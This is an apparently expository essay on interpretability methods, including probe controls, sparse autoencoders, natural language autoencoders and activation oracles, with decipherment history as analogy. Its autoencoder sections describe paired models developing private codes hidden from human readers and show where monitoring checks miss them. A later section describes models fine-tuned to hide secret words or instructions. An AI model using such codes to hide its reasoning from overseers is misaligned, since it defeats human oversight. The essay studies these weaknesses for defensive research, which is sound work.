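A real hidden message can pass such a control. The first letters of the 38 chapters of the *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, a book printed in 1499, spell a Latin sentence meaning "Brother Francesco Colonna madly loved Polia". The reader takes the letters in order and has no choices to make. Using letter frequencies from the Latin Bible, *A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* puts the odds against the first six letters alone at about 100 million to one. But any particular six letters would be unlikely, so it is better to calculate how often 38 random letters would form any sensible Latin. If Latin is as redundant as English, Shannon's formula gives less than one chance in 10^36, so the message is still very unlikely to be an accident.

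### Control tasks for probes

Testing a probe on new examples exposes one that only fitted random labels, but it can miss one that memorized the label for each word. A probe trained to label words as nouns, verbs and so on could memorize that "walk" is a verb. It would then do well on new sentences because they reuse the same words, even if it detected nothing about grammar.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and uses it wherever the word appears in the text, so "walk" might always be labeled an adjective. Because these labels don't depend on grammar, the probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the same method for a set of African-language texts.

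Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 96% on real parts of speech and 70% on random ones, its selectivity is 26 points. A more flexible probe might get 97% and 92%, a selectivity of 5 points, which would suggest that it could have reached most of its score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang found that on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

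*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that used prompts. It scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By selectivity, the gap between the two scores, it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Activations can contain the answers to a random task, contrary to the assumption behind selectivity. A word's random label depends only on which word it is, and activations usually carry that information, so a probe can get the control task right partly by reading the activation.

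Selectivity remains a standard check. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes a high value to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property. A high value is reasonable evidence that the information is present, but it doesn't show whether the model did anything to put it there. To test that, researchers can keep the labels unchanged and randomise the model.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

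A transformer with random weights has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on such networks and on their trained counterparts. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made three random versions of each. For the first, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and spread as the original weights. For the second, they did the same but kept the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. The third was the model's actual state before training.

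They also needed a case in which the method should fail, so they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token. The same word then had a different embedding every time it occurred.

For each SAE, the team sampled 100 features and had a large language model write a label for each one. The same model then used the label to judge which marked words in a text activated the feature. The team scored these judgements by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct example ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise-fed version stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also rebuilt the activations of trained and random networks about equally well in many settings. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower. This is consistent with an earlier result,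 where label scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

The team measured how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, even in later layers. A label like "the word 'Paris'" is easy to write and confirm, so a feature that responds only to that word can get a high score.

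Defenders of SAEs can fairly reply that the label "the word 'Paris'" is true of the random network, which does pass on the identity of its input, and that the SAE has found that information. Heap and colleagues concede the point and agree that some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation. They first circulated their paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and rightly changed the title to put the blame on the metrics. A high average label score is weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned, but it doesn't follow that a trained model's features are artefacts.

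Other researchers, however, found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts often correspond to rare words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare or correspond to any single input.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A type of analysis common at the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. A brain scan consists of thousands of small volumes called voxels, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan had 50,000 voxels and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of looking active by luck, about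 50 would.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" to mean an explanation that a full analysis returns for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Their simplest example repeats the mistake from the salmon brain scan, which was not correcting for the number of tests. They gave BERT, an early Google language model, random weights and tested many directions in its activations for a correlation with whether a film review was positive. Some directions passed, and the correction would remove them.

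In the harder cases, the effect is large and a correction doesn't help. The team trained probes to detect positive reviews in the trained BERT and in 100 copies with new random weights. Probes on the trained model did far better than guessing at every layer. But the permutation test didn't distinguish them from the probes on the random copies at any layer, although the gap grew towards the later layers. When the team probed for parts of speech instead, only probes on the middle layers of the trained model beat those on the random copies.

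Their third experiment concerned geography. Probes can predict a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations at the place's name, and researchers have examined this as a possible sign that models build a map of the world. The team kept a small Pythia model's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above. They scored the predictions by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average location. Probes scored about 0.45 on the embeddings alone and still scored about 0.38 after all the random layers. Scores were somewhat higher with the trained layers, and the random copies varied so little that the difference was about 25 standard deviations by the final layers. The trained layers therefore add some geographic information, but much of what the probe finds was already in the embeddings.

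*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that every such result come with a null, a measure of uncertainty and a statement of what kind of claim it supports. This need not take much compute, since twenty null runs are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and for some nulls each run takes a single pass through the model or less. The paper also states that no "dead salmon" can survive the test if the weights are fully random. This is slightly overstated, because up to one null system in twenty will still pass at a threshold of 0.05.

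### What a null control leaves open

Random layers can preserve much of the information they receive. Suppose a layer multiplies an activation *x* by a random square matrix *A*. Such a matrix almost always has an inverse, so if a probe with weights *w* can read a property from *x*, a probe with weights *wA*⁻¹ can read it equally well from *Ax*, because (*wA*⁻¹)·(*Ax*) = *w*·*x*. Real transformer layers are more complicated and do lose some information, but each one only adds to the activation it receives, so the original activation remains part of the sum.

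Even random embeddings give each word its own fixed list of numbers. The average over a film review therefore reflects which words are in it, and words like "excellent" and "terrible" are strong clues to whether the reviewer liked the film. When a probe succeeds on a random network, the information may really be present, but the comparison undermines the claim that training produced it.

A probe may score no higher on the trained model than on a copy with random weights, even if the trained model uses the information the probe reads. For example, the trained model might take the word "terrible" directly from its embedding and use it to predict the next word.

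The right control depends on the claim. Shuffled labels test whether the activations have any relation to the labels. Random weights throughout the model test whether training made a difference, and random layers above trained embeddings test what the trained layers contributed. For a verbalizer, a researcher might substitute an activation from an unrelated text or supply only the input text. For a supposed chain of latent reasoning, the researcher might substitute a random sequence of steps.

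*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought will lead to a correct answer when researchers insert them into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. Shuffling the labels across the whole chain would not rule this out. One control therefore gives all activations at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so a probe can still learn that early activations tend to succeed, but not which activations at a given position do. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

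Even a well-chosen null rules out only the explanations it was designed to test. A deception probe that had learned to recognise a topic instead would easily beat shuffled labels. More null runs would make the p-value smaller, but they wouldn't show that the probe detects deception. The signs Kircher restored on an obelisk would also have beaten any number of random guesses, though he couldn't read hieroglyphs.

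## Rebuilding the internal state from its description

One way to test a translation is to have a second translator who hasn't seen the original translate it back. If the result closely matches the original, the translation must have kept much of its content. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses this test to train a verbalizer, a model that describes activations in words. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a description is good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it.

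A computer can score any number of round trips because researchers already have the original activation to compare against. But a false description may score as well as a true one.

### How the two models learn

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the target model. One becomes the verbalizer, which receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where one token's list of numbers would normally go. It writes four or five short passages. The other becomes the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, about two-thirds of the way through the model for the paper's three main autoencoders. It reads the description, and a final step converts its last activation into a guess at the original.

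Plain copies of the model can't do this. The verbalizer hasn't been trained on inputs with a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The team therefore began with a "warm start". They cut texts off at random points and saved the target model's activation at the last token. They asked Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, to read each text and list what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text stopped. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

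One text, about the arrest of officials at the Korean court in 1519, broke off in the middle of "Joseon", the name of the dynasty. In its summary, Claude noted the formal chronicle style, expected an account of a cabinet meeting, and ended by pointing out that the name needed completing. Claude made these sensible guesses from the text, without seeing the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness", and accept that it introduces biases they haven't measured.

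The round trip comes in only at the next stage. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, training now tries to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The reconstructor can learn from this directly, because the effect of each of its weights on the error is easy to calculate. The verbalizer can't, because its output is a series of separate word choices, and there is no such thing as a slightly different word. It learns by reinforcement learning instead. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation, and training makes the word choices in the more successful descriptions more likely. If four descriptions led to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the last would become more likely and the first less so. A penalty also discourages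 the verbalizer from drifting far from the way it wrote after the warm start.

The loss only compares activations with each other, so it doesn't check a description against the text or against what the model did. The paper acknowledges that the loss doesn't require a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

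### How much of the activation comes back

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

For example, the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a mean of (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.2) for the first and (0.1, 0.6) for the second, the squared errors are 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13 and 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17, which average 0.15. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.70. A perfect reconstructor would score 1, and one that ignored the descriptions and always returned the mean would score 0.

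The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of training increased the FVE by roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the rise from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

The descriptions also became more informative. The team used five kinds of case in which they could predict something the activation should contain, such as a trait of the user, and the later descriptions revealed it more often. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA.

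FVE is an average over thousands of numbers, and much of the variation in those numbers may come from simple facts, such as the topic of the text and its last word. A description that gets those facts right could score well whatever else it contained, so an FVE of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the description is true.

### Looking for hidden codes

Two models trained together could develop a private code. The verbalizer might encode information in its choice of synonyms or the order of its points, and the reconstructor would learn to use it, while a human reader would see only ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering finished descriptions and measuring the FVE again. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Condensing a description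 to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but condensing also removes information, so the larger drop is weak evidence of a code.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, got a similar result from a released NLA for Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. A typical paraphrase of the description moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way toward the reconstruction for a different conversation, while shuffling the description's words moved it 15.2%. But about one paraphrase in twenty moved it more than 25%, and a person reading the text could not have told which ones would.

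A verbalizer can also work with a reconstructor it wasn't trained with. Anurin, whose results Denamganaï summarises, paired one model's verbalizer with another model's reconstructor and lost roughly 20 to 60% of the gains from reinforcement learning. So the two NLAs share much ordinary English, but each also uses some conventions of its own.

These checks would catch a code in the wording but could easily miss one in the content. If a verbalizer always wrote "mirror" when the text was about a lamp, translating the description into French would give "miroir", and the reconstructor could probably still decode it as "lamp". In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this kind in small artificial models, using template stories in which the truth of every claim could be computed. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording.

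Dingeto exposed these codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never been trained on the verbalizer's output. In the coded parts of the descriptions, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. This is a better test than paraphrasing because the new reconstructor has had no chance to learn the code.

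### True and false claims

NLA descriptions contain many false claims. Anthropic ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, split each description into claims and check them against the text. Haiku marked as correct 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people, places and works, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the subject of the text. For a text about a royal dynasty, for example, a description might name a king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the FVE rose.

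If false claims contribute nothing to the reconstruction, removing them should not increase its error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim increased the error more, on average, than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and the team calls the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

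Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a convincing interpretation of this ordering. They suggest that the reconstructor responds to how near a claim's wording brings it to the right activation, rather than to whether the claim is true. False claims close to the subject should then help and distant ones shouldn't, which is what the deletions showed. If the reconstructor responded to truth, neither kind should help. True claims help most because they are usually the closest. Šekrst and Geld also point out that if the loss did penalise falsehood, training should have reduced the rate of false claims.

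For their other check, the team ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens. In practice, Anthropic's researchers give more weight to repeated themes than to single statements. But neighbouring activations share much of their content, and the same verbalizer reads all of them, so it can repeat the same mistake.

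These checks covered only claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it, and not claims about what the model was planning or working out. Anthropic's evidence for that second kind of claim comes from an audit of a model with a planted hidden objective, tests of whether models recognise that they are being evaluated, steering with edited descriptions, and comparisons with SAE features and other tools.

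### Starting from false descriptions

In the summer of 2026, Zhang and Turner tested how much an NLA depends on Claude's guesses, which make up its warm start. They used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only what Claude wrote. With normal summaries, their control NLA reached an FVE of 0.70.

They first tested a harmless addition, ending every summary with the Roman senator Cato's line "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its descriptions of Qwen's activations. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total. It was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information, and it took up space in descriptions limited to 150 tokens.

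Next they made the addition harder to remove by asking Claude to work a love of Carthage into each summary, which Claude did with comparisons to the city's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end only two in 1,000 mentioned it, neither with affection, and one of those was a reference to Carthage College.

These two results are encouraging because they show that the round trip can remove something that came from the decoder. However, the Carthage material disappeared because it was useless for reconstruction, not because it was false.

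The third experiment separated the two. Zhang and Turner told Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write something related to them but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, Latin American textile pictures, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. These summaries were a poor starting point, since a reconstructor trained on them reached an FVE of 0.33 when given Claude's text, compared with 0.61 for one trained on normal summaries.

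Reinforcement learning then nearly closed the gap. The NLA that started from false descriptions finished with an FVE of 0.68, just below the control's 0.70. To test whether its descriptions had become true, the researchers took 1,000 texts that neither NLA had trained on and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge every claim in the descriptions, with partial credit for claims that were partly right. They called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the text, because nobody can directly check what Qwen was computing.

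| NLA | Final FVE | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The false NLA's output became slightly more accurate, but more than 99% of it was still wrong. The control's result is arguably more worrying, because its descriptions started out 21% plausible and training on the round trip cut that figure by almost two-thirds while improving the reconstructions.

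Zhang and Turner suggest that a description that is nearly all false can still rebuild an activation because its few true parts may be enough. Even when Claude wrote nonsense, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word matters a great deal for the reconstruction. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that, in an experiment with Gemma 3 12B, removing the final paragraph of a description, which deals with the last token, hurt the reconstruction much more than removing the other two paragraphs together. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA using only the final paragraph of each of Claude's summaries, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

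They also suggest that the false claims themselves carry information. Claude's false claims depended on the text it was reading, so a text about a textiles workshop would produce different ones from a recipe. A reconstructor could learn these associations and work backwards. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* supports this with an example in which replacing all the named things in a description (Bing Maps with Stripe Payment, Redmond with Austin) lowered the reconstruction score by 0.89, while changing the general framing from geography to financial accounting lowered it by only 0.003. About 90% of the specific claims in these descriptions were false, yet the reconstructor relied on them. Both suggestions could easily be right, since a correct last word and a consistent set of errors would each narrow down the possible internal states.

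In a quick follow-up run, the warm start used the last 64 tokens of the text instead of a summary. The finished NLA wrote loose imitations of the text rather than quoting or describing it. For a text about paleo recipes, it wrote a rambling paragraph about paleo cookbooks. The NLA scored 0.67, the same as a new control.

Zhang and Turner used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard setup for it. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate, so larger models may well produce more truthful descriptions, although the two teams used different judges and scoring rules, so their percentages are hard to compare. But the Opus 4.6 NLA had an FVE of only 0.61, lower than that of Zhang and Turner's less accurate NLA, so a high FVE is no reason to expect true descriptions.

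### Picking out an activation without describing it

Chalnev (2026) independently developed much the same method in *Cycle-consistent activation oracles*, training a verbalizer and a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B. The warm start was based on answering questions and predicting nearby words instead of on Claude's summaries. As a check, Chalnev described 1,000 activations, rebuilt each one from its description and looked for the original closest to the rebuilt version. The closest original was the one that had been described 95.7% of the time.

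Choosing one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, while a 150-token description has room for up to about 2,600 bits if the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens. The topic and the last word could supply those 10 bits even if everything else in the description were wrong. Chalnev similarly concluded that the result mostly confirms that the cycle is working. In one example, the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description was about Sarah giving away marbles.

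Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes on six yes-or-no questions, and the probes did better on all six. The descriptions also missed information about arithmetic. Given the activation at the end of a problem like "4 * 7 =", the verbalizer never produced the correct two-digit answer in 50 attempts, and only about half the descriptions included the right first digit. A linear probe on the same activations got the first digit right every time, so the activations did contain it.

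Denamganaï tested more directly whether the NLA's descriptions describe an activation accurately or only distinguish it from others. The first test, on 40 conversations, compared reconstructions from the NLA's own description of an activation with reconstructions from descriptions of activations in other conversations. The right description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. Then another model edited the descriptions to change a single claim, for example from "trademark" compliance to "copyright" compliance. The original description gave the closer reconstruction in only 60.2% of these comparisons, with a margin of error that included 50%, the score for guessing. Changing one claim increased the reconstruction error (the angle between the rebuilt and original activations) by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78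 degrees.

One weakness of this experiment is that Denamganaï had to assume the NLA's original description was true, which the accuracy figures for such descriptions make doubtful. When the original claim was also false, neither option was true, and the expected score was 50%. The 60.2% may therefore understate how strongly the reconstructor favors true claims over false ones. The result is still good evidence that the reconstructor is barely sensitive to a change in one claim.

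Dingeto came to a similar conclusion after altering 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen NLA, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made a clear difference to the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, because in a control the method often missed a topic known to be in the activation. Changing the names in the Bing Maps example was disastrous, but that change replaced all the names at once. If several words suggest the same kind of text, altering one leaves the others in place. Denamganaï estimated that altering about 62 tokens would move a reconstruction by as much as it already differs from the original activation.

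Šekrst and Geld explain why this matters most for claims about the model's reasoning. Suppose a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of "sorry" to rebuild the state. The claim about the model's decision can then be true, false or missing with little effect on the score, although it is the part an overseer would care about.

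### Why a cipher is different

Codebreakers also use a round trip. Someone who has solved a simple substitution cipher can publish the table of replacements and the English message, and anyone can then apply the table to the message and check that the result matches the ciphertext. A ciphertext of 1,000 letters takes about 4,700 bits to specify. By the figures used earlier for Shannon's method, the table takes 88 bits and the English message about 1,500, so fewer than 1,600 bits reproduce the whole ciphertext without errors.

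The decrypted text is convincing because it is English. The exact match is not evidence by itself, because any table, used backwards, turns the ciphertext into some string of letters that will always regenerate the ciphertext. The codebreaker could choose the table but not which strings count as English. If the ciphertext were random, the expected number of tables that would turn it into English would be about 2^(88 − 3,200), which is effectively zero.

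In an NLA, the weights of the two models take the place of the table. Qwen2.5-7B has about seven billion weights at 16 bits each, or more than 100 billion bits for the verbalizer alone, and reinforcement learning adjusts these weights specifically to make the round trip succeed. The match is also approximate, since an FVE of 0.70 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. The warm start trained the verbalizer to write English about any activation it receives, so its English, like Kircher's grammatical Latin, doesn't show that the reading is correct.

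Researchers can test a finished NLA on new activations, for which its weights can't simply have memorised the answers. If the round trip succeeds on new text, the description must contain information about that particular activation, and that information must have been present in the activation. A verbalizer that wrote equally fluent but generic text every time would fail this test.

But successful reconstruction doesn't establish what the words in a description mean. A codebreaker's English has to make sense to people who had no part in the solution, whereas an NLA's reconstructor learned to interpret descriptions from the verbalizer that writes them. The two may therefore share a private code. Zhang and Turner's two NLAs give contradictory descriptions of the same internal state, yet each can rebuild the state from its own description, so successful reconstruction can't show which description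 is correct.

The round trip also doesn't rule out the problem of the Irish user, where the decoder draws a conclusion that the target model had not drawn. Chalnev warns that a verbalizer might solve a maths problem while describing it. If the answer helped the reconstructor, training would reward the verbalizer for including it.

Researchers have proposed several repairs. Denamganaï suggests adding a training term that rewards descriptions that distinguish true accounts from closely matched false ones, but this requires knowing beforehand which accounts are true. Dingeto tried rewarding a verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward rose mainly because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, and a separate check on individual claims showed no improvement.

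Dingeto then changed the target model instead, training it alongside small classifiers that kept chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small but real language model, independent probes read the chosen content reliably, but a new verbalizer got it right only 44 to 46% of the time.

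## Testing a reading against a known answer

A bilingual gives a decipherer the right translation of at least one text. The decipherer can use it to work out what the signs mean, or can build a system from other evidence and then check that system against the bilingual. The decipherer can't use the same bilingual for both, because a system chosen to fit a translation will agree with it.

### Two names and a second decree

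The Rosetta Stone carries the same decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts, hieroglyphs and demotic. The Greek text names King Ptolemy, and the surviving hieroglyphs include a group of signs inside an oval, or cartouche. Scholars suspected that cartouches enclosed royal names, and the English scientist Thomas Young matched this one to Ptolemy and proposed sounds for its signs. But a decipherer can divide the signs among the sounds of a name in several ways, and the name alone isn't enough to determine which is right.

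In 1822 Jean-François Champollion obtained a second name from an obelisk from Philae, in southern Egypt. The obelisk has two cartouches, and the Greek inscription on its base mentions a Ptolemy and a Cleopatra. One cartouche matched Ptolemy's on the Rosetta Stone, so the other was probably Cleopatra's. If the signs stood for sounds, the sign for *p* should come first in Ptolemy and fifth in Cleopatra, the sign for *o* third and fourth, and the sign for *l* fourth and second. All three signs were in the expected places. Cleopatra's name also had the same sign, a vulture, in the sixth and ninth places, where the Greek has *a*.

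The *t* didn't fit, because the two names used different signs for it. Champollion proposed that Egyptian scribes had more than one sign for the same sound. He was right, but allowing this can also make a wrong decipherment seem to fit, so he needed more names to check it. He read Alexander, Berenice and a series of Roman emperors, using each name to test the values he already had and work out a few new ones. Later that year he found that the values also worked in the names of much earlier Egyptian kings, such as Ramesses. Some scholars still doubted his system when he died in 1832.

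In 1866 the German Egyptologist Karl Richard Lepsius found another decree at Tanis, in the Nile Delta. Priests had issued it at Canopus in 238 BC in honour of Ptolemy III. It has the same three scripts as the Rosetta Stone, but its hieroglyphs are far better preserved. By then Egyptologists had built a long list of sign values and a grammar without using this text. Their translation of the hieroglyphs agreed with the Greek.

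This was good but imperfect evidence. Lepsius could see the Greek while he worked, so he could have favoured readings that matched it wherever the Egyptian was ambiguous. But he couldn't quietly change sign values that other people had been using for decades. The decree was also the same kind of document as the one on the Rosetta Stone and only 42 years older, so it was weaker evidence for readings of religious texts from two thousand years earlier.

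Scholars had a similar test for their readings of Anatolian hieroglyphs, which were once used in what is now Turkey and Syria. By the 1930s they agreed on many readings without having a long bilingual text. In 1946 Helmuth Bossert and Halet Çambel found one at Karatepe, in Phoenician and Luwian. It confirmed much of the earlier work and supplied many new meanings. Yet scholars kept misreading several of the most common signs until the 1970s, because a translation gives a word's meaning but not its pronunciation.

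### Questions that need no activations

To test a reading of a language model against a known answer, researchers have to create the test case themselves. Early tests of verbalizers relied on general knowledge. A researcher would give the target model a sentence about the United States, pass the activations to the verbalizer and ask for the country's currency. The right answer is the dollar. But the verbalizer is also a language model, so it can produce that answer from its own training once the activations indicate that the sentence was about the United States.

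In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined how much of verbalizers' success comes about this way. They use "privileged information" to mean information that people can get from a model's internal states but not from its input or by prompting it. They tested two methods. Latent Interpretation Tuning trains a verbalizer to answer questions about activations and gives it the activations of every token in the text. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into a copy of the model that has had no extra training. It tries each layer of the copy in turn, and the usual scoring counts the result as correct if the right answer appears in any of the outputs.

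The questions covered six topics, such as which sport an athlete plays and which constellation a star belongs to. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, with no activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trained verbalizer and the baseline both scored 0.64 on average. Patchscopes scored 0.38, despite its many attempts. On Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 0.68 and the trained verbalizer scored 0.61.

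The verbalizer and the baseline had equal averages on Llama, but their scores differed by type of question. The verbalizer did better on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and worse on where dishes come from (0.45 against 0.58). The scoring also covered only the first 20 tokens of each answer, which put the wordier baseline at a disadvantage. A good score on these questions is therefore no evidence that the verbalizer reported information from the target model, though it may have done so.

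A verbalizer doesn't receive the text, so Li and colleagues had to check whether it could recover the text from the activations. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text this way. Given the activations of every token at layer 15, it reproduced unfamiliar text almost word for word. They then gave the recovered text and the question to an ordinary Llama, which again averaged 0.64. This shortcut is called text inversion, because the verbalizer in effect rebuilds the text and answers from that.

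The text recovered from a single activation was much rougher. In one example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" came back as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Even so, answers based on these rough versions matched Patchscopes on about half the topics.

### Facts that only the target model knows

A better test uses a fact that the target model has learned, that doesn't appear in the input text, and that the verbalizer can get only from the target's activations. Researchers can set this up by fine-tuning the target (training it further) on a small set of new texts. They then run the target on a prompt that doesn't mention the fact and give the activations to a verbalizer that wasn't trained on those texts.

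Li and colleagues built a set of such facts called PersonaQA, made up of biographies of and interviews with fictional people. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. There are three versions. In the original, the facts match stereotypes associated with the names, so a person's name is a clue to their country. For the shuffled version, they gave the same facts to different people. For the fantasy version, they invented both the names and the facts.

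The table gives average accuracy over the six questions, calculated from the published scores on Llama. The baseline is a model given only the text. The last two rows come from a larger fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten possible answers to each question, so they aren't directly comparable to the rows above.

| What the target model learned | What the verbalizer learned | Text-only baseline | Trained verbalizer |
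|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped facts | Nothing new | 15% | 33% |
| Shuffled facts | Nothing new | 1% | 4% |
| Invented facts | Nothing new | 0% | 0% |
| Invented facts | The same invented facts | not tested | 24% |
| Nothing new | Invented facts | not tested | 27% |

The verbalizer was mostly guessing from the names. It scored 33% on the stereotyped facts and 72% on the country question, but its accuracy fell sharply when the names were no longer a clue. When it read activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the ones that model had learned.

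The zero on invented facts could mean either that the decoder missed the facts or that the activations didn't contain them. The target had learned the facts, since it could answer questions about them, but it might not have recalled a person's favourite food while reading only the person's name. To find out, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the larger set. The probes averaged about 25% on people left out of their training data, compared with 10% for guessing among ten equally common answers. The activations therefore probably contained some of the information, but not much.

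The last row is a clear case of projected readings. The verbalizer had been trained on facts about these people, but the target was an ordinary Llama that had not. If the verbalizer were reporting what the target had learned, it should have failed completely. Instead it scored 27%, slightly more than the 24% it scored when both models had learned the facts. There were few possible answers, so lucky guesses account for part of both scores, but they can't explain why the score didn't drop when the target lacked the facts. Patchscopes showed the same pattern, scoring 37% when the target hadn't learned the facts and 35% when it had.

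Using a verbalizer from another model family could avoid the problem of shared knowledge, but when Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six general-knowledge topics. They allow that better training might fix this. All their models were fairly small. A larger verbalizer might report more of the target's knowledge, though it would also have more knowledge of its own.

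### Activation oracles and the secret word

Activation oracles, developed by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, did better. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples, with far more varied tasks than the earlier verbalizers were trained on. They trained each oracle only on the original version of its target model, then used it, unchanged, on copies that they or others had fine-tuned to hide something.

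Their best-known test uses 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each hinting at a different secret word, such as "gold" or "moon". The word appears nowhere in the prompt, and only the activations indicate which copy the oracle is reading. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

In another test, the target, Llama 3.3 70B, followed an instruction written in base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters, and kept the instruction secret. The oracle scored 59% against 52%. However, Anthropic notes that prompting could get the target itself to reveal the secret in this task, without looking at activations.

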